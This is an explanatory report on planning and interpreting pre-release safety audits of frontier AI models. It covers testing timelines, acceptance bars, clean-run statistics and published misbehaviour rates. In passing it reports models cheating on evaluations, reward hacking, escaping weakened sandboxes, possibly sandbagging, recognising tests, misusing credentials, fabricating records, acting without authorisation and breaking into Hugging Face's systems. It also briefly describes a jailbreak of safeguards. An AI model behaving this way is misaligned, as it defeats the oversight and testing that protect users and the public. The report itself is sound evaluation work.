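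The argument for such clauses is that a safeguard prevents little harm if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. It still blocks some legitimate users, who may move to a product with weaker safeguards. According to Stelling and colleagues, the Frontier Model Forum has argued that fixed thresholds could put a developer at a disadvantage when competitors take fewer precautions.

Critics reply that the least careful developer sets the standard for everyone. Suppose OpenAI's filters stop 95% of dangerous requests and a competitor's stop 40%. OpenAI could let its figure fall to 50% and still be more protective than the competitor. Only its own estimate of the overall risk would give it a reason not to. If each of ten releases adds 10% to the risk already present, the total rises to 2.6 times the starting level. Ziosi and colleagues call this gradual increase a "boiling frog" dynamic.

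A baseline with a fixed date avoids the drift. OpenAI's biology threshold uses the tools of 2021, which stay the same no matter what competitors release. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons gives the best AI models of 2023 as an example of such a baseline. A company could tie its acceptance bar to a fixed year and report marginal risk separately, so that the decider sees the comparison but cannot use it to lower the bar unnoticed. Currently, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group considers the risk from other developers' models whenever it judges the company's safeguards, and the three conditions do not apply to that step.

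The clauses are easiest to defend for a model that only matches models already on the market. The developer of the most capable model has no equivalent release to point to, and a firm bar matters most in that case.

### How the commitments have changed

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy committed the company not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever competitors did. Anthropic dropped its unilateral pause commitments in February 2026 and gave three reasons. First, it often could not tell whether a model had passed a threshold or only come close. Second, governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and federal action on AI safety in the United States had made little progress. Third, a single company might be unable to provide the safeguards that more capable models would need. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which considered protecting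 model weights against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible". The company said it could have complied easily by defining the future safeguards loosely, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

Anthropic still commits to delay in two situations, both involving models that can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. Neither commitment covers a close race in which only some developers are careful, which seems the most likely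 case. Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in that situation.

Anthropic published its reasons for loosening its wording, so readers can at least dispute them. Other developers have loosened theirs with less explanation. Stelling and colleagues compared successive versions of two policies. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold as accelerating AI research substantially, for example to twice its 2020–2024 rate, and later replaced this with "historical rates". It also added a provision that lets it consider marginal risk. xAI removed a commitment to have outside red teams test its safeguards, and in several places changed "would" to "may". Public wording is imperfect evidence of what a company does internally, and some of the original commitments may have been badly designed. But without published reasons, outsiders cannot tell whether a change fixes a bad commitment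 or just weakens the policy.

OpenAI was already assessing Astra when it announced in August that it would revise its framework, so the people writing the new rules knew which model would have to meet them. OpenAI did need new rules, because the 2025 text required staff to "halt further development" of a Critical model until the company had specified suitable safeguards, which it had not yet done.

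Some of the changes made the rules stricter. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes new monitoring that samples every token, the small unit of text that a model processes, and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. The monitoring uses about 20% more computing power, and OpenAI made it mandatory for reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as Sol. The model that broke into Hugging Face's systems had run without this monitoring because, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, the company had underestimated the model's abilities.

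### Three bars for the invented example

In the invented example, the chief technology officer and the lead auditor sign three bars before the first test.

| Harm | Measure | Bar | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent does something its user did not authorise | Share of agent tasks with at least one such action | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 | 95% |
| Criminals use the model for hacking | Repeatable ways past the cyber safeguards | None in 40 tester-hours | Depends on the testers' skill and effort |
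| A serious weakness of any kind | Critical findings still open | None | Depends on the auditors' judgement |

If the agent handles a million tasks a day, the limit on unauthorised actions still allows it to overstep in almost 1,000 of them. Most of these cases might be minor, such as editing a file the user had not mentioned, but if one in 100 were serious, there would be about ten of those a day. The company therefore cannot rely on this limit alone. It also has to write down what counts as authorised, with examples, or the auditors will have to decide case by case while they count.

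The budget of 40 tester-hours is roughly one person's working week. OpenAI suggests a similar measure for red teams, success relative to resources spent. A bypass counts as repeatable if a second tester can reproduce it from the first tester's notes. Determined attackers will spend far longer than 40 hours, so a pass shows only that skilled people need more than a few days' work to get past the safeguards.

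The bar on critical findings covers weaknesses that nobody planned to test for, which partly answers Anthropic's objection to fixed tests. "Critical" here is a severity rating, not OpenAI's capability level of the same name. Auditors assign the rating after they discover a weakness, so a team in a hurry will be tempted to argue for a lower one. The company therefore defines a critical finding now, as a weakness that could cause serious harm to people outside the company when no existing safeguard reliably prevents that harm. The finding stays open until the engineers have fixed the weakness and an auditor has confirmed the fix. A critical finding also allows the lead auditor to use the two-day hold.

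If the model misses any of the three bars, the company cannot release it as planned, and the chief technology officer must choose between a limited release and a delay. An inconclusive result counts as a miss. The two signatories may tighten a bar at any time but may loosen one only before testing begins. Anyone who wants to launch despite a miss must ask for a risk acceptance and leave the original number on the record.

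## Planning the audit against a fixed date

The six auditors in the invented example have ten working days to test the model against the three bars. Under the European Union's code of practice, at least 20 business days, twice as long, is appropriate for most test methods and serious risks. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, gives the same figure for substantially new systems. Yet many outside auditors of real models have had less than ten days.

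### How long outside auditors get

miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the testing times that developers and auditors have published, using Claude Opus 4.6 for the research and spot-checking the results. These are some of the entries:

| Model | Launch | Auditor | Time | Where published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days | METR's report |
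| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days, with an earlier checkpoint | System card |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week | METR's report |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days, or "three weeks" | System card; METR's report |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks | METR's report |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | A week or less | System card |
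| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days | System card |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days | System card |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | System card |

The testing times do not fall steadily, since METR had longer with GPT-5 than with o1-preview a year earlier. They also may not represent the industry, because many developers do not publish testing times. An auditor who receives a model a week before launch may get less than a week of testing. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported in July 2026 that researchers often share a single connection to the model with other testers and quickly reach its usage limits.

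Sometimes an auditor has too little time to produce any result. Apollo Research received one checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second on 26 January, and the model launched on 5 February. Apollo expected the experiments it needed to take a long time to develop, so it gave no formal assessment. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September without letting the UK institute test it first. The institute could still find problems later, but Anthropic could no longer fix them before launch.

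According to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), auditors with one to three weeks can try basic prompts, public benchmarks and known attacks, which often reveal only obvious weaknesses. They usually cannot design new tests, build special tools for the model or repeat a test that went wrong. With 20 business days or more, they can do these things, but the developer has to supervise them for longer and may have to postpone the launch.

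### The Financial Times report and OpenAI's reply

In April 2025, eight people who worked at OpenAI or tested models for it told the Financial Times that the company had cut the time for testing new models from months to days. TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025) reports that testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release and found some of its concerning abilities only after two months. Sources said testers had less than a week with o3, which OpenAI was about to release. One person testing o3 called the change "reckless".

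According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, OpenAI defended the shorter tests by saying that automation had made testing more efficient, and Johannes Heidecke, who then led its safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. A former technical employee also criticised OpenAI for testing checkpoints that it later developed further, and the company replied that these were nearly identical to the final models. When Obsolete, another publication, asked about the story, an OpenAI spokesperson referred it to the newly updated Preparedness Framework.

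The published testing times partly support the newspaper. METR had at least 15 days with o3 and o4-mini, which is more than a few days but far less than six months. The comparison with GPT-4 is also imperfect, because its testers in 2022 had to invent many of their methods. A team today starts with a large collection of tests and might find in days what once took two months. That advantage disappears when a model has a new kind of ability that nobody has written a test for.

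Automation helps most with tests that were already quick and less with tests in which experts must probe the model. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had run one demanding test of the second kind only on older, weaker models. In this test, engineers fine-tune a copy of the model on specialised data, such as biology data, to find out how much it could help a determined attacker. OpenAI replied that no standard requires such fine-tuning and that it documents its methods openly.

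By July 2026, some testers told Axios that they had days for testing when they used to have weeks. Testing had also become more expensive, because the strongest models score highly on routine benchmarks and harder ones use more computing power. A client asked the evaluation company EquiStamp for a harder version of a cybersecurity benchmark, based on serious unpublished flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive said that he would have to buy such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, competing with the Russian and North Korean governments. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said that testing times were short and access was limited because the arrangement was voluntary. Testers depend on the companies for access, so they "have to stay on their good side".

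A developer can also move the deadline. Anthropic's first scaling policy required a new round of tests every three months. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished the latest round three days late because its teams used the time to improve their elicitation. Some of its tests still lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. The company extended the interval to six months to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation". The extension made sense for the quality of each round, but it also allowed Anthropic to develop a model for longer between rounds. Anthropic was changing a deadline it had set for itself, which is easier than moving a launch that customers are waiting for.

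### Steps in planning

When the date is fixed, the auditors have to decide early what to test and what to leave out. They start by freezing the checkpoint. The developer names the exact version it intends to launch, and the auditors record its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the weights. If anyone alters the weights, the hash no longer matches. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a law requiring developers to file each checkpoint's hash with an auditor, then wait at least ten calendar days before using that checkpoint internally for anything but safety testing. The wait could start from the first checkpoint, the final one, or one similar enough to represent the final one. Starting from the first would let a developer use up the waiting period before the launch version exists.

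The freeze should also cover the model's standing instructions, tools and filters, because changing any of them can alter what users receive.

Next, the developer lists what has changed since the last model the auditors tested, including training data, tools, safeguards and intended users. Auditors can reuse an old result only if nothing on the list could plausibly alter it. For example, GPT-5.5 Pro is the same underlying model as GPT-5.5 but uses more computing power to answer. According to the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI generally treated results for GPT-5.5 as good evidence about Pro, but tested Pro separately where the extra computing power could matter. It mattered on a test of the practical laboratory knowledge needed to make biological weapons, where, with refusals excluded, GPT-5.5 scored below the expert level of 80% and Pro scored 81.67%.

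A quick test can help show whether old evidence still applies. Before testing GPT-5.5, OpenAI decided that a 30% jump over the previous model on a set of biochemistry questions would call for further investigation. The score rose by 1.35 percentage points. The Frontier Model Forum considers lighter testing reasonable when improvements are small, but advises developers to investigate unexpectedly low scores as well as high ones, because a low score may mean that the test is broken or that the model is underperforming on purpose.

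Slow tests that need experts should begin on the first day. The Forum estimates that developers can finish automated comparisons within days, but that testing for a particular dangerous skill can take up to a couple of weeks, or longer if the first results are worrying. Auditors should write and debug these tests on older models before the frozen checkpoint arrives. They can also ask for deeper access to save time. Charnock and colleagues expect auditors to get reliable results from fewer samples if, for example, they can see the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words.

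Starting early also leaves time for repairs. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described a cycle of testing, fixes and more testing. If a red team reports on the last afternoon before the deadline, the developer has no time to fix the problems and test again.

Auditors also need time to interpret results. METR tried to estimate the length of software tasks, measured in human working time, that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete with a 50% success rate. But the model often cheated, in one case by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. METR did not consider either number robust.

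Before the first test, the auditors and the decider also agree on what would stop the launch. The acceptance bars settle most of this, but the plan must also list the tests that have to finish. Auditors can mark these as "blocking", the word OpenAI used for the alignment evaluation that GPT-6 Astra needed before internal use. If time runs short, they drop only other tests, and the launch can't go ahead until the blocking ones finish.

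Finally, the auditors record any tests they drop and why. OpenAI disclosed that it ran only 34 of the 40 challenges in one hacking benchmark because it had technical trouble setting up the rest. SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5 and did not systematically test whether jailbreaks could defeat its biological safeguards, so it remained uncertain whether a highly motivated user could bypass them. Without such a record, whoever decides on the release could mistake a test that was never run for one that found no problems.

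### When the checkpoint changes

A test result applies to the version tested, because further training adjusts the weights throughout a model and can change behaviour that nobody was trying to change. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic describes an early snapshot that occasionally hallucinated instructions from Jones Foods, a fictional company in published AI research, to play down animal welfare. The final model did this much less often, although Anthropic had done nothing to target the problem. This change was an improvement, but unplanned changes can also make a model worse.

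When a new checkpoint replaces the one being audited, the failures already found remain more useful than the tests the model passed. A jailbreak that worked on the old checkpoint is still worth trying on the new one, and an auditor can often do this within hours. But 10,000 agent tasks without a serious failure give only indirect evidence about a model with different weights, so the auditors need to run those tasks again. Tests of the servers or of staff access remain valid as long as the new version runs on the same systems.

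A late change to a model can mean that auditors test a different version from the one released, as happened with GPT-5.5. SecureBio tested two checkpoints from 2 to 9 April 2026, and OpenAI released the model on 23 April. The tested versions "differ slightly" from the released one, so SecureBio planned to repeat its evaluations and report any differences. SecureBio's pre-release report identifies the checkpoint that produced each score, so readers can tell which results might need updating.

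The safeguards changed as well. In six hours of expert work, the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak that succeeded on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the institute could not check the final setup because the version it received had a configuration problem. OpenAI says this setup blocked all the verified high-severity jailbreaks from separate outside red-team campaigns. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) objected that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. The separate campaigns are some evidence, but they do not replace a retest by the people who found the flaw. Setting aside a day for that retest and checking beforehand that the testers had the right version could have avoided the problem.

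Starting earlier causes a different problem. Charnock and colleagues point out that a model may change so much during 20 business days that auditors end up testing something too different from what the company releases. But if auditors wait for the final checkpoint, they miss harm that a model does during development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which happened much earlier. A sensible compromise is to use early checkpoints to get the tests working and to watch for dangerous behaviour inside the company, then base the launch decision on tests of the frozen version.

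### Ranking the tests in the invented example

In the invented example, the auditors want to run five tests. An automated suite measures the model's abilities, and a red team attacks its safeguards. A test of agent behaviour counts unauthorised actions over many tasks. A review of the release infrastructure covers the systems that will run, monitor and protect the model. The fifth test would repeat the policy tests that the previous model passed, which check whether a model refuses prohibited requests.

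The tests would take 95 person-days in total, but the auditors have only 60. For each test, they estimate the chance that it will change their recommendation, because a test that cannot do so is of little use for this release decision. They then divide that chance by the number of person-days the test requires.

| Test | Person-days needed | Chance of changing the recommendation | Percentage points per person-day | Person-days given |
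|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated capability suite | 5 | 30% | 6.0 | 5 |
| Agent behaviour | 15 | 35% | 2.3 | 15 |
| Safeguard red team | 25 | 40% | 1.6 | 25 |
| Release infrastructure | 20 | 15% | 0.75 | 15 |
| Repeat policy tests | 30 | 5% | 0.17 | 0 |

The red team has the best chance of changing the recommendation but ranks third, because it takes five times as long as the automated suite. The top three tests use 45 person-days. The auditors spend the remaining 15 on infrastructure, skipping the checks whose failure would do the least harm. They record the policy tests as "not tested on this model" rather than "passed", and add the date of the previous model's result.

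The cuts only slightly reduce the chance that the audit will change the recommendation. Suppose the tests are independent and the shortened infrastructure review keeps three-quarters of its chance of changing the recommendation. Then there is a 76% chance that at least one test will change it, compared with 78% if the auditors ran all five tests in full. If they had instead spent their 60 days on the automated suite, the red team and the policy tests, the chance would have been only 60%.

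The estimates are guesses, informed at best by earlier audits, so the auditors should check how far off they could be without changing the ranking. The red team would still rank above infrastructure if its chance were 19% instead of 40%. A more serious weakness is that the calculation treats every day of a test as equally useful, when the first days of red-teaming probably reveal more than the last. If a long test has separable parts, the auditors should rank each part on its own.

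The ranking also counts every changed recommendation as equally important, though some faults do far more damage than others. To allow for this, the auditors can multiply each score by a severity weight. Suppose a missed infrastructure fault, such as one that lets a thief copy the model's weights, would do four times as much harm as a fault missed by any other test. Infrastructure then scores 3.0 and moves to second place, ahead of agent behaviour and the red team. Infrastructure gets its full 20 days, and the red team's time drops to 20 days.

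Any weight above about 2.1 has the same effect, because infrastructure then ranks above the red team. The auditors therefore only need to agree on whether a missed infrastructure fault would be more than about twice as harmful, not on an exact number. Even if they agree that it would be, the new plan reassigns only five person-days. The lead auditor keeps the original plan, judging that such a fault would not be that harmful because the model stays on the company's own servers and engineers can switch it off. A lead auditor who worried more about theft could reasonably choose the other plan.

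The auditors use the ranking to decide how much time each test gets and the calendar to decide when it starts. Three auditors begin red-teaming on the first day and report each bypass as soon as they can reproduce it. Two others begin by testing agent behaviour, and one runs the automated suite during the first week. Each auditor moves to infrastructure after finishing, the last on the final day. The plan has no spare time, so if the engineers repair a serious fault, the auditors use some of the infrastructure hours to check the repair and record what they left out.

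Now suppose the engineers deliver an improved checkpoint at the end of the sixth day. The auditors have used 36 person-days and have 24 left. Repeating the automated suite and the agent test takes 20, which leaves four, or 32 hours, for the red team. But the cyber bar requires 40 tester-hours without a repeatable bypass. The auditors could reach 40 only by shortening the agent test, which would then cover fewer tasks, and they would have no time left for infrastructure. If they stop at 32 hours, the result is inconclusive and counts as a miss.

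The company can still launch the old checkpoint on time if it passes the remaining tests, or it can postpone the launch and test the new one properly. The chief technology officer and the lead auditor choose between these options before the first day. If the weights change after the freeze, the ten days start again, unless the lead auditor states in writing which results still apply and why.

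## Judging evidence about what the model does

If a model breaks into a test network without cheating, that shows it can break into that network. Failure is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the skill, or the testers may have given it poor tools, too little time or badly worded instructions. Tests of behaviour have a similar weakness, because a model that did nothing wrong in 600 tasks may still do something wrong in the next 600.

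### Capability results as lower bounds

The time limit alone can determine whether a model passes a test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models took control of the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours per solution. If AISI had stopped every run after 40 hours, it would have recorded at least half of GPT-6 Astra's successes as failures.

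AISI said the results "should be read as a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). A bigger budget, better supporting software or a human guiding the model could improve them, though AISI did not measure by how much. But the test was easier than a real attack because no human defenders watched the network, AISI had turned off one Windows protection that worked poorly in the simulation, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The results are therefore a lower bound on the models' skill against this network, but much weaker evidence of their chances against a real company. An auditor should report those two conclusions separately.

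To avoid underestimating a model, OpenAI tests it at its most capable settings and with the best available scaffolds, which are programs that give a model tools or organise its work. A model might also sandbag, or underperform on purpose. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports, from Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report, that a model could do this to improve its chances of release or to reduce the monitoring it faces. If OpenAI suspects sandbagging, its framework calls for a way of testing that overcomes it, or else a cautious upper estimate of what the model would have scored if it had tried.

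Weak elicitation produces false reassurance. Suppose auditors think there is a 30% chance that a model has a dangerous skill. A good test would detect the skill 80% of the time if the model had it, and would raise a false alarm 10% of the time if it didn't. If this test finds nothing, the chance that the model has the skill falls to about 9%. If poor elicitation lowers the detection rate to 40% and the test finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 22%.

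A low score can mean that the model lacks the ability being tested, or that the test gave it too little time, too few tools or too few attempts. Auditors should therefore report the time limit, the tools and the number of attempts next to every low score. If the test allowed much less than an attacker would have, the score should hardly affect the recommendation.

High scores can mislead as well. A success shows that a model is at least that capable only after someone has checked how the model achieved it. NIST, the US standards institute, uses the term "solution contamination" for cases in which an agent solves a test task with information it would not have in the real situation, such as an answer it found online. AISI has people read the records of its published capability tests to check that cheating has not inflated the scores, but its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*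 warns that faster release cycles may leave outside testers too little time for these checks.

### Automated suites and expert studies

An automated test suite is the cheapest way to notice a jump in ability, but its questions are usually proxies for the ability that matters. A biology benchmark might test whether a model can explain why a laboratory procedure failed, not whether a beginner could carry it out with the model's help. A benchmark also stops distinguishing between the best models once they get nearly everything right.

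Experts can follow up on an unexpected answer and try a different approach. Uplift studies compare novices working with and without the model, and the Frontier Model Forum also considers them stronger evidence about real-world risk. But these studies can be too small to show whether the model helped. Suppose 7 of 20 novices succeed with the model and 4 of 20 without it. Even if the model made no difference, a gap at least that large in the model's favor would occur by chance about one time in four.

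With ten days, auditors can use the suite to decide where the experts should look. If the suite and the experts disagree, a success that an expert has demonstrated and checked should count for more than a low automated score, because the low score may be due to poor elicitation.

### "Below the threshold" and "not shown to be above it"

An auditor who writes that a model is below a capability threshold is claiming that the tests would probably have revealed the dangerous ability if the model had it. "Not shown to be above the threshold" means only that nobody has found the ability, which is also true of an untested model.

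Under OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group can conclude from low automated scores alone that a model lacks High or Critical ability, which is a stronger claim than that the model scored low. This inference is reasonable if the tests catch nearly every model that has crossed the threshold. OpenAI says it wants tests with this property, called high recall, but recall is hard to measure when few models have ever crossed the threshold.

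Anthropic's recent system cards show how a developer's confidence can shrink. Anthropic uses the label CB-1 for the ability to help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, and CB-2 for help with novel ones. In its September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic treated the model as having reached CB-1 and placed it below CB-2 with some uncertainty. In November, after a study with biology experts, it did not place version 5.2 at CB-2 either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, complained that Anthropic had stated no number that would have triggered the higher level. Without one, readers cannot tell whether the model came close or whether any result would have changed the conclusion.

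In August, OpenAI applied stricter security rules to Astra before it was certain about the model. Waiting for certainty would have left Astra under weaker protection for about three weeks.

The following wording would keep the claims apart in a recommendation:

| Conclusion | Evidence behind it | Effect on the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold | A checked success at the dangerous task | Require the safeguards for that level |
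| Cannot rule it out | High scores on proxies, or an ambiguous expert study | Require the same safeguards until better evidence arrives |
| Not shown to be above it | Low scores with limited elicitation | Ask for more testing; do not count this in favour of release |
| Below the threshold | Low scores despite strong elicitation, including by experts | Ordinary safeguards are enough for this risk |

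### How many clean runs are enough

If an agent completes *n* test runs without misbehaving, the 95% upper bound on its rate of misbehavior is about 3/*n*. This assumes that the runs are independent, meaning that the outcome of one has no bearing on the others. If the agent misbehaves in a share *p* of tasks, the chance of seeing *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance is 5%, because at any higher rate a clean result would be even less likely. Taking logarithms of (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small rates, ln(1 − *p*) is approximately −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*.

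In the invented example, two auditors spend most of their time building realistic tasks and checking the method for marking them. They then do 300 runs a day for two days, and the agent does nothing unauthorised in any of the 600. The 95% upper bound on the rate of unauthorised behaviour is therefore about 3/600, or 0.5%. The acceptance bar requires 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, so the model does not meet it.

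Completing 600 runs without a failure does not show that the model is within the limit, though the product team may argue that it does. A model exactly at the limit would do this 55% of the time, and one that overstepped twice as often would do it 30% of the time.

At one million tasks a day, the possible results translate into events as follows:

| Runs | Failures | 95% upper bound | Most failures per day consistent with that bound |
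|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0 | 0.5% | 5,000 |
| 600 | 1 | 0.79% | 7,900 |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 4,750 | 1 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The last column gives upper limits, not forecasts. After 600 clean runs, the true number of unauthorised actions could be anywhere from zero to 5,000 a day. If one in 100 is serious, 5,000 would include about 50 serious ones.

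The auditors need about 3,000 clean runs to meet the bar. They still need 2,400, which will take eight more working days. Because the infrastructure review fills the rest of the schedule, those days come after the planned launch date. Extra computers would speed up the runs but not the reading of the records. The auditors should report that the model has not been shown to meet the bar, which is different from saying it is unsafe. Under the rules the company set beforehand, an inconclusive result still counts as failing to meet the bar.

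If one run fails, the auditors need about 4,750 runs in total. They should choose between the two designs before they start. If they plan 3,000 runs and extend the test to 4,750 only after seeing a failure, a model exactly at the limit gets a second chance to pass, which raises its overall probability of passing from 5% to about 7.6%.

The longer test is also less likely to fail a good model. A model that oversteps once in 10,000 tasks, a tenth of the allowed rate, would fail the 3,000-run test about 26% of the time but the longer test only 8% of the time. A company with a good model therefore has a reason to pay for more runs.

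No practical number of runs can rule out the rarest failures. At 300 runs a day, the three million runs in the bottom row would take about 40 years. If a harm would be unacceptable even once a day, the recommendation must be based on other evidence, such as limits on what the agent can access.

### When the formula fails

The formula assumes that 600 runs are 600 separate pieces of evidence. If the auditors ran 25 tasks 24 times each, they have fewer. In the extreme case, where the model always behaves the same way on a given task, they have only 25, and the upper bound rises from 0.5% to about 11%.

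Most cases lie in between. Statisticians divide the number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of repeats of each task and ρ (rho) is the correlation between repeats. With 24 repeats and a correlation of only 0.1, the 600 runs give about as much information as 180 independent ones, and the upper bound is about 1.6%. Adding different tasks would help more than repeating the same ones.

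The tasks also have to resemble real use. If 2% of customers' tasks involve payments, a representative sample of 600 contains about 12 of them. Twelve clean runs cannot rule out a failure rate of 22% on payments. Short tasks leave a similar gap because they give an agent few chances to carry on without permission, as GPT-6.1 Astra did. Auditors can test the risky kinds of task more heavily, calculate a failure rate for each kind, and weight the rates by how common each kind is among customers.

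Auditors can also miss failures. AISI used a language model to look for cheating in its test records, and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the model may have missed some cases. If the checkers in the invented example catch only 80% of unauthorised actions, the auditors need about 3,750 clean runs instead of 3,000. They can estimate this percentage by planting known failures among the records and counting how many the checkers find. Asking the agent is no substitute for these checks, because models in AISI's experiments described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time.

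### What published rates can support

Developers and outside testers now publish misbehaviour rates that look comparable but come from very different tests. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker in early December 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes one of the tracker's 17 benchmarks, which uses 25 scenarios to measure reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without really doing the task.

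Anthropic tested whether its models would leave a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain them. Help Net Security reported that the company deliberately weakened the sandbox and ran more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. A model failed if it used credentials or files from outside the sandbox.

AISI analysed 475 runs for each of five models on hacking exercises with set rules. It had not prompted any of the models to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the cheating rates.

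| Test | Lower rates | Higher rates |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan, reward hacking | GPT-6.2 Astra 0.8%; Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 4.1% | Grok 4.7 50.9%; Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8% |
| Anthropic, leaving a weakened sandbox | Mythos 5.2 3.1%; Opus 5.5 3.3%; Sonnet 5.5 5.1% | Mythos 5.1 21%; Mythos 5 39% |
| AISI, cheating in hacking exercises | Mythos Preview 7.8%; Opus 4.7 9.1% | GPT-5.5 11.4%; GPT-5.6 Sol 12.6%; GPT-5.4 14.1% |

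Small differences in the table may be due to chance. GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs, which is consistent with a true rate between about 11% and 17% if the runs were independent. The range for GPT-5.6 Sol is about 10% to 16%, so the test does not establish which model cheats more. Mythos Preview's range, about 6% to 11%, lies below GPT-5.4's, and that difference is probably real. In Anthropic's test, the gap between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 could easily be due to chance, but the drop from 21% to 3.1% between Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 is far too large to be.

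The testers chose situations that invite misbehaviour, so an auditor can't simply multiply these percentages by a million tasks a day. Suppose an agent takes 0.8% of its chances to cheat. If one customer task in 100 offers such a chance, it cheats 80 times a day. If one in five does, it cheats 1,600 times. Gray Swan argues that the rate should be very close to zero because agents meet these chances "many times a day in ordinary work", according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. To use the tracker's figure, an auditor therefore needs to sample real tasks and count how many offer a chance to cheat.

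The choice of scenarios can more than double a model's measured cheating rate. Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of Gray Swan's tests but 11% on CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, as IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports. It still ranks as the most trustworthy model on CheatBench, and Grok and Gemini models do badly on both, so the broad ranking seems more reliable than the exact rates.

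The gap is even wider for Mythos 5.1. It left the weakened sandbox in 21% of scenarios, but the unwanted actions that Anthropic described from its monitoring occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. A completion is a single response, and an agent may produce dozens during one task. At 50 completions per task, a rate of 0.01% could mean misbehaviour in up to 0.5% of tasks, five times the limit in the invented example. Anthropic's monitors may also have missed some cases. Even so, much of the gap must exist because ordinary work seldom requires a model to break out of anything.

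Some of these results should affect a recommendation more than others. A rate of 50% on Gray Swan's tracker is a good reason to oppose letting an agent work unattended until the developer can explain the rate with its own tests. A rate of 0.8% makes a serious problem less likely, but the missing 2,400 runs are still needed. Anthropic's sandbox results support the claim that version 5.2 is better contained than 5.1, which favours replacing 5.1 with 5.2. However, auditors still need to review more than 50 escapes, any one of which could reveal a flaw serious enough to delay the launch.

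Some evidence shows that a model can fail but not how often it does. OpenAI gives AI agents large amounts of computing power to search for situations in which a model misbehaves, adjusting each attempt to the model's last response. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that these searches found models using other people's credentials and fabricating replacement records without telling the user. Because the agents search for failures deliberately, the number they find doesn't show how often customers would encounter one. Auditors should treat each failure as a finding to be rated for severity and repaired, then build a fixed test around it to measure how common it is.

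### Models that recognise a test

These rates apply to real use only if a model behaves the same way there as it does in tests, and that assumption is getting harder to defend. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that in 96% of runs in a pre-release test by AISI, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Anthropic also found that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 said they suspected they were being tested more often than its other recent models did, and said that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

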